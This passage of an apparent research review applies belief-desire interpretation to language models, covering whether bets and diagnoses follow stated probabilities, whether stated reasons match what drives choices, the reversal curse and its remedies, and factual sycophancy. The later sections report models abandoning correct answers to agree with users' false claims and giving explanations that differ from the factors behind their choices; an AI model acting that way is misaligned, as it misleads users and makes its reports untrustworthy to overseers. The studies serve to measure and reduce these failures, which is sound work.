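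Pal and colleagues asked models to estimate probabilities for open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probability and had them bet to maximize one of two stated objectives. A model that believes an event is 60% likely should bet on it when the market says 50% and against it when the market says 70%. No model followed its own stated belief in more than 79% of its bets, and the GPT models often bet against theirs more than half the time. Under one of the objectives, most models' bets were further from the best available bets than not betting at all.

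Risk aversion explains small bets or refusals to bet, but not bets on the wrong side. The directions that each model chose under the two goals had a correlation of about 85% to 90%, so the bets weren't simply random either. Most of the models could also bet correctly on something as simple as a fair coin. The models may have bet on whichever outcome they thought more likely and given too little weight to the price. A model that did this would bet on an event it thought 60% likely even when the market priced it at 70%. Someone who knew of this habit could predict the bets well, but they would be relying on the design stance.

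#### Testing beliefs without knowing the desires

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that doesn't require the experimenter to know what the model wants. They gave four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, to GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each model for the probability of the condition in one conversation and for a decision in another, using 200 cases per task with five repetitions. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

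If a model's stated probability that a patient is ill reflects all the information the model has about the diagnosis, its decision to diagnose the patient or not should not help predict illness any further. Suppose the model gives 200 patients a 60% probability of illness and diagnoses 100 of them. If those 100 turn out to be ill more often than the other 100, the decisions must have used information that the stated probabilities left out.

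All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. Risk aversion can't explain the failures, because it affects how sure a model must be before it diagnoses anyone, and these patients all have the same stated probability. A distorted scale can't explain them either, as long as a higher stated probability always goes with a stronger belief. Noise could explain some of them, because a stated probability that varies from reply to reply loses information about the patient.

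The failures were mostly small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other three models. For two of those three, the data were compatible with no improvement. The average reduction was 16% on heart disease but only 2% on fever, so a stated probability may summarize what a model knows about the diagnosis better in some fields than in others.

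Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations. Six more fit a weaker version of the pattern, and only Llama on the fever task went against it. This is evidence against the reading that the number has no connection with the choice. The models that did well on these tests were not always the ones with the most coherent probabilities, so a model can meet the use standard fairly well while doing poorly on coherence.

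#### Whose goal does the model act on?

Two further experiments seem to disagree. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models accept or decline contracts and compared the decisions with the models' own estimates of their chances of success. Nearly all the decisions were consistent with a model accepting whenever its estimate passed a threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often stated their uncertainty accurately but acted as if the penalties for mistakes were almost zero, even when they were severe.

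Both could be right, because a model can consistently apply a threshold that is wrong for the penalties in the prompt. It would pass a test that infers the threshold from its choices but fail one that calculates it from the stated penalties. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a finding by Yamin and colleagues that models tend to go back to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones, which fits this explanation. In such cases the predictor wrongly assumes that the model adopted the goal it was given.

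*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models rank expressions of probability in much the same order as people do but assign them higher probabilities. A user who says something is "unlikely" may therefore leave the model with a higher estimate than intended. Smolin and Wilder found that even weaker models' actions vary systematically with a degree of belief, although the models may not hold it as a probability. The strongest models they tested came closer to acting on the probabilities they stated.

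*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) emphasizes the difference between acting on a stated probability and that probability being right. A model may bet exactly as its estimates require even when they are badly wrong. Such errors do no harm when the goal is to predict what the model will do rather than what will happen in the world.

### Stated reasons and actual choices

Models also explain their choices, and someone might use those explanations to predict the next choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether the reasons models give match the factors that drive their decisions.

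In one experiment, models chose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In one set the options were drugs, rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The other two sets concerned public policies and software. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model had to pick the option that would give the best five-year outcome and name the attribute that mattered most. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended thinking.

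For every model, setting and subject, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems. The regression gives each attribute a weight and multiplies it by the difference between the two options' ratings. The results add up to a score:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, each d is A's advantage over B on one attribute (in steps from −2 to 2), each b is that attribute's weight, and b₀ allows for a general preference for A or B.

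Suppose the weights are 2.0 for efficacy, 1.2 for safety and 0.8 for durability, and b₀ is zero. Drug A is one step better on both efficacy and durability, drug B is two steps better on safety, and they tie on adherence. The score is 2.0 + 0.8 − 2.4 = 0.4, which gives A a probability of about 60%. The regression predicts A, with efficacy as the main driver because it contributes most to that choice. If the model chooses A but its stated main reason is durability, the regression predicts the choice correctly, but the stated reason doesn't match the main driver.

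On 100 new problems, each in four versions, the fitted regressions matched 80.4% of the models' choices. A rule that gave every attribute equal weight was 11% less accurate, so the models' particular priorities mattered. But the attribute that the model named matched the one that the regression identified only 61.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software without extended thinking to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy with extended thinking. Asking the model to score each attribute's importance in a fresh context produced about the same overall match rate, 61.3%.

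The gap between 80.4% and 61.0% makes the stated reasons look less accurate than they are. Freedman and Toni identified the driver of the choice that the regression predicted. When that prediction was wrong, the driver usually favored the option the model had rejected, so even a perfectly accurate explanation wouldn't have matched. Such explanations could therefore have scored at most about 80%. Close calls also account for some of the mismatches. In a separate analysis of the models' actual choices, the named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of the cases where the top two attributes were closest, but in only 11.0% of those where one was clearly ahead.

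However, a model could do fairly well without any insight into its own decisions, just by naming an attribute on which the chosen option was better. Often only one or two of the four qualify. The models rarely gave absurd reasons. When the experimenters replaced durability with the symmetry of the drug's packaging or the thickness of the border on its label, the models named the replacement less than 1% of the time.

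Freedman and Toni got better evidence by changing the options. They took 314 cases in which the attribute the model gave as its reason differed from the one the regression identified, and removed the information about one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute the regression identified changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model named changed it in 36.0%. Setting both options to "medium" on the attribute instead changed the choice in 59.6% and 30.6% of cases, respectively. So when a model's explanation and its past choices point to different attributes, the past choices are a better guide to its next choice.

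The stated reason fails the use standard in these cases because something else influenced the choice more. The fitted priorities do better, since they predict new choices and altering the attributes they rank highest tends to change what the model does. Freedman and Toni call these priorities "superficial belief" and limit the claim to the kind of decision they tested. Someone using the intentional stance can accept that the model has such priorities without trusting what it says about them.

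### Do models have stable preferences?

The weights in that regression resemble desires more than beliefs, since they reflect how much a model cares about safety or durability. Mazeika and colleagues made a much broader claim about desires in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave models many choices between pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome, could explain the choices. No such function exists for an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The models' preferences were highly coherent, and more so in larger models.

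Other researchers have found that models' preferences depend on how they are elicited. According to Freedman and Toni, Rozen and colleagues found that the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how the researchers asked about them, and Gu and colleagues found that models' stated preferences differed substantially from those revealed by their choices. Shen, Clark and Mitra's *Mind the Value-Action Gap* compared the values that models stated with 14,800 actions that might express those values, across 12 cultures and 11 social topics. It also found substantial mismatches, which varied by scenario and model.

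These results don't contradict *Utility Engineering*. A model's choices between pairs of written outcomes could all fit one utility function while its answers to a questionnaire about values fit a different one. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their standards for beliefs, but we can extend them to desires. Preferences that change with how they are elicited would then fail the uniformity standard, and stated values that don't affect actions would fail the use standard. If a model chooses coherently in one format, we can reasonably predict its other choices in that format. To predict what it will do as an agent, editing files and following a user's instructions, we also need evidence from that setting.

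## Why can a model recall a fact in one direction and not the other?

Someone who believes that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, and wants to answer truthfully, will say "Tereshkova" if you ask who the first woman in space was. This prediction only requires the person to infer "B is A" from "A is B," and when we take the intentional stance we normally assume that believers can make much longer inferences. Yet a language model that has learned "A is B" in training often can't answer a question that needs "B is A." Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

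Recalling a fact in only one direction isn't a form of paraphrase sensitivity. The answers to "Who is Tereshkova?" and "Who was the first woman in space?" are different halves of one fact, so a model could answer every rewording of the first question correctly and still be unable to answer the second.

### The invented celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. To control whether a model saw the name or the description first, they had GPT-4 invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time." They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, continuing its training on a small set of new documents. The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and always after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn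 that such facts can be reversed.

They then asked about the first two groups in wordings that the training documents hadn't used. The largest version of GPT-3 gave these results:

| Order in training | Correct when the question followed that order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because answers had to match the expected text exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name.

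A model can have partial knowledge of a name and still answer wrongly, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability the model assigned to the correct name, given the description, with the probability it assigned to a random name from the training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no reliable difference in any run. In 11 of the 12 runs, the correct name was slightly less probable. A person who had half forgotten a name would usually still find it more likely than someone else's.

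Berglund and colleagues also tested facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked for the child of each parent, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten tries per question. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so a consistent believer would have scored close to 100%.

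This second test is weaker evidence, because Berglund and colleagues didn't know the order in which GPT-4's training text stated the facts. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid answering questions about private individuals. But Llama 1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### What next-word training rewards

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time.'" Training adjusts the weights to make each word more probable given the words before it. If A stands for the name and B for the description, the adjustments raise

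log p(A) + log p(B | A)

where p(B | A) is the probability of the description once the name has appeared. To answer "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" the model needs a high p(A | B), the probability of the name once the description has appeared. That term isn't in the sum. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the same explanation: training on "A is B" directly reinforces only the prediction of B from A.

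A Bayesian reasoner who knows how likely each name is, and how likely each name makes the description, can use Bayes's theorem to calculate which name the description probably belongs to, without learning the reverse direction separately. But a network predicting the next word has to produce the name directly from the description, without going through the candidate names. The weights that let it produce the description from the name don't necessarily let it do the reverse.

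*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. One block of the model's weights links names to descriptions, and another links descriptions to names. Training on facts in the forward order updates the first block but leaves the second at zero, so when the model is given a description, the correct name scores the same as every other candidate. This matches what Berglund and colleagues found when they compared the right name with a random one.

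Ordinary text states many facts in both orders, but a model can learn from such examples without learning the general rule for reversing a fact. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained a model from scratch on 20,000 made-up relations and the reversals of all but 200 of them. The model scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. In their explanation, training stores what the model has to predict in a document, but not what else the document implies. The model therefore learns each reversal in the training text as a separate prediction, which doesn't help it with the missing ones.

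Models can usually recall well-known facts in both directions because people have written them down both ways. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that many other facts occur rarely, or only once, and that some very familiar text runs in one direction only. When they tested GPT-4 in March 2024, it could give the line that follows "our flag was still there" in the American national anthem, but it gave the wrong line when asked what comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave."

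### When a list of answers makes things worse

The order of the training text also affects whether a model can recognize an answer. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the celebrity experiment with six open-weight chat models and added four-option multiple-choice questions.

Models that had learned a celebrity's name before the description scored below 4% when asked to produce the name from the description, but they picked it out of four names 65% to 78% of the time. Models that had learned the description first could produce the name 85% to 94% of the time, but they picked it out of four names only 22% to 31% of the time, which is about chance. Belief-desire prediction gets this second result badly wrong, because we would expect anyone who can answer a question unaided to recognize the answer in a list.

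Lin and colleagues explain both results by models' tendency to start recalling from names. When they told models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, most of those facts began with a name. One model had learned in training that Uriah Hawthorne composed the first underwater symphony. When the question listed four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it, and chose him. If training put the name first, the model can recall the description for each listed name and choose the one that matches, but the names don't help it recall the descriptions if training put the description first. Longer training didn't remove the problem, and practice questions helped only with the celebrities they covered.

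### The same fact in the context

A model that learned "Plato taught Aristotle" in training can say whom Plato taught but not who taught Aristotle. It can answer both questions if the sentence is in its context. *Latent learning*, by Lampinen and colleagues, uses this example to show that the model lacks only access to the sentence when it fails at the reversal.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the documents about invented celebrities and put the same documents in the context of another. The second copy answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly. The fine-tuned copy got almost none right, because it always picked names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description. GPT-3 had shown the same contrast. Even its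 smallest version, with 350 million parameters, reversed at least 96% of the facts that Berglund and colleagues put in its context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the curse reflects how training stores facts, not a failure to recognize that the relation is symmetric.

The context helps because it holds both halves of the fact, so the model can look back and copy the half it needs. But the model has to learn to do this, and it can learn from training documents that state a relation in both orders. In one experiment from *Latent learning*, a model trained on such documents answered reversed questions very well when it received the relevant training document with each question. Without such documents in its training, it scored only about 12%.

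When predicting a model's answers, it therefore matters a great deal whether the fact is in the model's context or only in its training data. If a user pastes in a company's staff list, or an agent looks it up, we can expect the model to answer both "What does Ana Ruiz do?" and "Who runs payroll?" If the list was only in the training data, a correct answer to the first question is weak evidence that the model will answer the second correctly. This fits the idea that beliefs belong to instances, since an instance with the list in its context behaves as if it believes what the list says, while one without it may not.

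Fine-tuned models can, however, answer some reversed questions about facts that belong to a larger body of knowledge. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, it can use the second fact to work out that eagles are birds, without reversing the first. In Lampinen and colleagues' test of this, which used nonsense words, the fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversed questions, but not as well as a model with the documents in its context.

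### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to train on both directions. Golovneva and colleagues' reverse training uses each document twice, once as written and once backward, with the words inside each name kept in order. "Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Cruise," so the model has to predict Cruise after Pfeiffer. A variant that reverses random chunks of text worked best on the invented celebrities. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it raised accuracy on reversed questions from 0% to 99% when the answer was a name, and from 4% to 70% when it was a description.

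The gains on real facts were smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with reversed text and asked it to name celebrities from their parents. It gave the right name within ten tries for 10.4% of the questions, compared with 3.9% for a model given the same amount of ordinary training. In another test, which used invented biographies, a reverse-trained model could recover 99% of full names from six biographical details, but none from a date of birth alone. The name came after all the other details in the reversed biographies, so the model had learned to predict it from the whole set.

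Models reason well about text in their context, and Lampinen and colleagues used this to expand the training data. They had a model read the training documents and write out what followed from them, including reversals, then added those inferences to the data. A model fine-tuned on the expanded data was almost as accurate on the invented celebrities as a model with the documents in its context. But someone has to repeat this process for each new set of documents.

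#### One stored fact or two?

Another approach changes the training task from predicting the next word to filling in blanks. A blank can fall anywhere, so the model sometimes has to predict the name from the description. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines whether a model trained this way stores one fact that it can use in both directions or two separate facts, one for each direction.

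Two kinds of fill-in-the-blank training reached 86.4% and 45.0% accuracy on reversed questions about the invented celebrities, while next-word training stayed near zero. Repeating the fill-in-the-blank training without ever blanking out the name reduced accuracy on reversed questions to 0%, although the model could still read the whole sentence in both directions. So the improvement came from practice at predicting the name, not from seeing the text after it.

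Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity as it answered a question and its reverse. If both answers drew on one stored fact, the two patterns should be more alike than the patterns for unrelated facts, but they were far apart. A simple classifier also couldn't reliably distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between that fact and another one. With one training method it confused reversals with unrelated facts, and with the other it mainly confused them with facts about the same person. These results suggest that the model stores the two directions separately, but they don't establish it. The researchers measured activity just before the model produced its answer, and since the two questions have different answers, the patterns could differ at that point even if both drew on one stored fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues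 acknowledge that the classifier could also have missed a more complicated link.

Diffusion language models, which fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right, have a similar problem. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that reading in both directions reduces their reversal failures but doesn't eliminate them. The paper distinguishes between a fact being available in a model and being reachable from a particular question.

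### How current reasoning models do

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, applied a similar distinction to 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. To test whether each model had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they showed it the passage leading up to each fact and checked whether it could supply the rest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Calderon and colleagues then removed the passage and asked about each fact in both directions. "Direct" questions asked for whatever came second in the Wikipedia text, and "reverse" questions asked for what came first.

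Without reasoning before answering, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts from direct questions and 74% from reverse ones. With reasoning, the gap shrank from nine points to two. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reverse questions when they couldn't reason first. But the gap is small compared with the near-total failures in the celebrity experiments, probably partly because other pages state many of these facts in the opposite order. The results are therefore a good guide to how models handle encyclopedia facts, but they don't test pure reversal well.

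For a purer test, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, on documents about invented celebrities, then trained it further to reason about what it had learned. When it answered without reasoning, it failed on reversed questions even with 16 attempts at each. Reasoning brought it well above chance, but its single-try accuracy stayed low, well below that of a model given the documents in its context.

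The model's written reasoning shows how it found the answers it did get. Asked for a free-diver who had swum with the mythical Kraken, the model went through the invented celebrities one at a time. It recalled that one was an architect and another a hoverboard racer, and rejected each because the description didn't fit. This was a rough version of the Bayesian calculation, in which the model proposed names and checked each in the direction it had learned. It never went directly from the description to a name. The method works only if the model proposes the right name, and Chaudhry and colleagues had given it extra practice at producing the names. It also fails when the model misremembers a description.

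Reasoning helps with other hard-to-recall facts too. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning produced correct answers to simple factual questions that models otherwise almost never got right. But when a model made up facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be false. We should therefore expect a reasoning model to correctly answer most reverse questions about well-documented subjects, but we should be less confident that it can do so for obscure people and private documents.

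### Do people have the same problem?

People also find some material easier to recall in one direction. We recite the alphabet more slowly backward, and Berglund and colleagues cite several psychology experiments in which people recalled sequences less well in reverse. In one, Li and Lewandowsky (1995) found that changing the study material's visual and spatial features affected backward but not forward recall, and they argued that the two depend on different mechanisms. Berglund and colleagues also mention research in which other primates often failed to carry what they had learned over to the reverse order.

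The comparison with people works best for text learned by heart. Someone who knows the anthem may have to sing it from the beginning to find the line before a given one, much as the reasoning model had to go through the celebrities. The comparison works less well for facts. People may forget who directed a film, but if they know that Daphne Barrington directed it, the title normally brings her to mind. Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as stark as the one they found in models.

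Part of the difference may lie in episodic memory, the memory of particular events. A person can remember reading a sentence and then use it in either direction, as a model does with a sentence in its context. *Latent learning* connects this with old experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, and later went straight to the food or water when they needed it. The rats had stored information of no use at the time. A language model's weights seem to store much less information of this kind, although letting the model retrieve old documents partly makes up for this.

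Calderon and colleagues suggest a closer parallel with the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people can't produce a word they know but may get it with effort or recognize it when they see it. Models show both effects. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the link in both directions. Lin and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a model can start from each option and recall forward, so it can recognize the answer without any link from the question back to it.

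### What does a one-way model believe?

Suppose a model can say what Daphne Barrington directed but not who directed "A Journey Through Time." Attributing a belief about this to the model still predicts its answers to many new questions about Barrington. The zeros in the celebrity experiments might lead an interpretationist to deny that the model has the belief and say it has only learned to continue one piece of text with another, but that would mean giving up those predictions. We also couldn't explain why reasoning recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues' reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of those they hadn't stored.

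A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" seems to learn something tied to a starting point, such as Barrington's name, and not to a particular string of words. Another possible explanation is that the model believes only that people write this sentence and has no view about Barrington. This would explain why order matters, because a sentence has an order and a fact doesn't. Berglund and colleagues observe that training teaches models to predict what people would write and not what is true, so a model might even infer the reversed fact without ever writing it. However, a belief about one sentence wouldn't help with questions in new wordings, and GPT-3 answered those well as long as the order was the same, though seeing each fact in 30 wordings may have helped. Nor would such a belief support further inferences, yet Chaudhry and colleagues' model could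 combine two facts from separate training documents to reach a third, about as well as when it had the documents in its context.

The remaining possibility is that the model has a belief that some cues can't retrieve, which is close to what philosophers call fragmented belief. This accounts for the forward answers, the recognition and the benefit of reasoning, and it may be the best attribution for GPT-5 and similar models. It is less plausible for a small fine-tuned model that responds to only one kind of cue, and there may be little difference between a belief this hard to retrieve and a one-way association.

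If we attribute to a model a belief that some cues can't bring out, the attribution will fit any behavior unless we specify in advance which cues will work. The beliefs attributed to Dennett's lectern have the same problem. For the model, we can specify that a cue should work if it came before the answer in the training text, or if the model can reason its way to such a cue. This rule lets us predict the reversal failures instead of explaining them away, but it comes from knowing how developers train language models, so using it means taking the design stance.

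## What changes when a model gives in to a user?

Suppose a chatbot says that Saturn's largest moon is Titan, the user replies "I think it's Rhea," and the chatbot agrees. Someone who assumed that the chatbot believed its first answer and wanted to answer truthfully would have expected it to keep that answer, or at least to ask for a reason.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) call it factual sycophancy when a model moves toward a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject. They treat it as a form of in-context updating, in which a model revises an answer because of information in its context while its weights stay the same. Users usually want models to do this, but the context can also contain false claims.

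There are at least three explanations of the switch to Rhea. The model may have revised its belief, taking the user's word as evidence. The predictor then only underestimated how far the model trusts users, which is a case of misattribution. Or the model may have kept its belief and agreed because it wanted the user's approval, so that the belief went unused. Or it may have picked up the word "Rhea" from the context without weighing it as a claim, which would make it doubtful that the model had a stable belief about the moon at all. The explanations predict different behavior:

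| | Revised its belief | Sought approval | Took up the answer string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose claims move it most? | The most reliable source's | The user's | Anyone's, about equally |
| What if the user can't see the reply? | No difference | It keeps its answer | No difference |
| What if the user objects but names no other answer? | It gives up only loosely held answers | It gives way | It keeps its answer |

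### How much should a user's word count?

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives its own answer a probability of 90%. A user who is right 70% of the time asserts the other one. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of the user's answer becomes

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 0.21

Suppose a model is 90% confident in one of two answers, and a user who is right 70% of the time gives the other. The probability that the user's answer is correct should rise only from 10% to about 21%, so the model should become less sure but keep its answer. Switching would be rational only if the user were more reliable than the model is confident, which here means right more than 90% of the time. The 70%-reliable user should change the model's answer if its confidence is 55%, because the alternative would rise from 45% to about 66%. The 90% threshold also holds with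 four or ten options, provided the model's doubts and the user's mistakes are spread evenly over the alternatives.

On a logarithmic scale, the model's answer starts with a lead of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the user's claim pushes against it by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The answer flips only if the push is larger than the lead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures the lead and the push separately, because a model that rarely flips may be hard to push or may just have started with a large lead. Yao and colleagues also cite experiments in which repeated pushback overturned more answers, even though repeating a claim adds no new evidence and so should add no push.

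In practice nobody knows how reliable a user is, and Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes's theorem as a standard for judging updates, not as a description of what models do. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) use a test that requires no numbers. They count a reply as sycophantic only if the user gave a cue, the model shifted toward it, and the shift made the reply less well grounded, for instance by dropping a needed correction. A model that changes its answer because of good new evidence meets the first two conditions but not the third.

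Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, work around the missing reliability figure by using the model's own numbers. They calculate from these what the model should conclude from new evidence, as in Pal and colleagues' diabetes test. They also compare how the model responds to a user's prediction and to the same prediction from an unnamed third party, since anyone's opinion may carry some information. On questions about how conversations end, what is moral and what a culture accepts, models shifted toward the user in ways that evidence didn't account for. These shifts mostly moved answers further from the calculated ones in models that already overreacted to evidence, but sometimes happened to move them closer in models that underreacted.

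A model can be stubborn and still overreact to disagreement. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer just because they had chosen it. The models also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted the answer than to advice that supported it. Someone who knows only how confident a model sounds could therefore overestimate or underestimate how readily it will change its answer.

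### The case for approval-seeking

Approval-seeking became the standard explanation for why models give in to users after Sharma, Tong and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* in 2023. They found sycophancy across commercial assistants. They also found that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer, as do the models that developers train to predict people's ratings. Developers use such ratings in posttraining, so a model could learn that agreeing with users gets higher ratings.

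In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured how easily models give in to a user. In their FlipFlop experiment, ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged each answer without suggesting a different one. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. GPT-4 changed 13% of its answers and Claude 1.3 changed 62%.

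How often models changed their answers depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. They changed 27% of their answers after "Are you sure?" and 57% when the user added "I don't think so." When the user also claimed a doctorate in linguistics, they changed only 47%. Claimed expertise should never make an objection weaker evidence, although linguistics has little to do with most of the questions. But every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones (30% compared with 10% for GPT-4), as we would expect if the models' doubt about their answers played a part.

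If models learn to seek approval through preference training, which uses human ratings, they should become more sycophantic during that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models' scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after it. Preference training also made two of the three families less likely to abandon correct answers when challenged on factual questions.

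Yao and colleagues also found that models gave way before being trained on ratings. They compared 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers, while versions trained only on sample exchanges gave way more often. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found the highest rates in base models. Base models are hard to test in conversation, and the two groups used different methods. Yang and colleagues had another model judge free-form replies, while Yao and colleagues used the probabilities of single letters. Both results weaken the argument that training on ratings makes models seek approval, but neither rules out approval-seeking, because a model could learn deference by imitating deferential sample replies.

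### Who makes the claim, and who sees the answer?

Shapira and colleagues tested the approval explanation more directly on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the suggestion tempting, they used the wrong option that another model had picked as most plausible. They varied who endorsed it.

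A professor, a textbook, several agreeing sources or a lookup tool changed the models' answers far more often than the user's opinion did. In a separate test, the models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. Even the 20% source deserves a little weight on a ten-option question, because guessing would be right only 10% of the time. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. If these changes came mainly from a desire to please the user, the models would have chosen the user's option more often.

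An unsupported claim still influenced models more when it came from the user than when the user attributed it to a friend or another person. The evidence is nearly the same in both cases, so the difference may be left over from approval-seeking or from a trained habit of deferring to whoever is speaking.

Shapira and colleagues then changed who would see the answer. In one version, the model read that the user would see its reply and could respond. In the other, it read that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both. Separate checks showed that the models understood who would receive the reply and used that information when it affected the best choice, so they had not simply ignored the instructions.

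This result is strong evidence against the explanation that the model calculates what will please its reader. It is weaker evidence against an ingrained habit of agreeing, which might operate whether or not anyone reads the answer. Both versions also told the model that only factual correctness affected its score. This could have suppressed approval-seeking in both, but if it did, something other than approval-seeking was still changing the answers.

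#### Opus 5 and Sonnet 5

Models that follow users' suggestions more often also follow credible sources more often. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. A test that included only users' suggestions would have made Opus 5 look like the better reasoner, when much of the difference is that it adopts fewer suggestions from either source.

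For half of the questions behind these figures, the model had first answered wrongly and then received a correct suggestion. If both halves count equally, Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 56% of users' false suggestions, since accepting every correct one would account for only 50 of its 78 points. By the same arithmetic, Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the correct suggestions from credible sources. Measuring exactly how far either model departed from the rational benchmark would also require knowing its confidence in its first answer. But neither model's behavior is a good fit for an agent that weighs each claim by its source.

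Differences in confidence could explain why one model is swayed less than another by every source. To control for this, Shapira and colleagues told individual models not to defer to users. The instructions mentioned only the user, but the models also followed credible sources less. The drop in deference to users was closely correlated with the drop in deference to credible sources (0.87 among the frontier models).

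### Removing the weights behind the behavior

The two tendencies could move together without depending on the same parts of the network. Shapira and colleagues therefore looked for weights that support sycophancy in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model had given way to a user who suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one. For each weight w, they estimated how much harder the sycophantic reply would be to produce if the weight were zero:

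predicted change in loss = −w × (∂ℓ/∂w)

Here ℓ is the loss, which rises as the reply becomes less probable, and ∂ℓ/∂w is how fast the loss changes with the weight w. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set 1,000 of the model's billions of weights to zero, choosing from the highest-scoring ones left.

On new questions, Llama gave in to users 38% of the time, down from 57%, and Qwen 29%, down from 51%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. Most scores on general tests changed little, including the score on a test of learning new labels from examples in the context.

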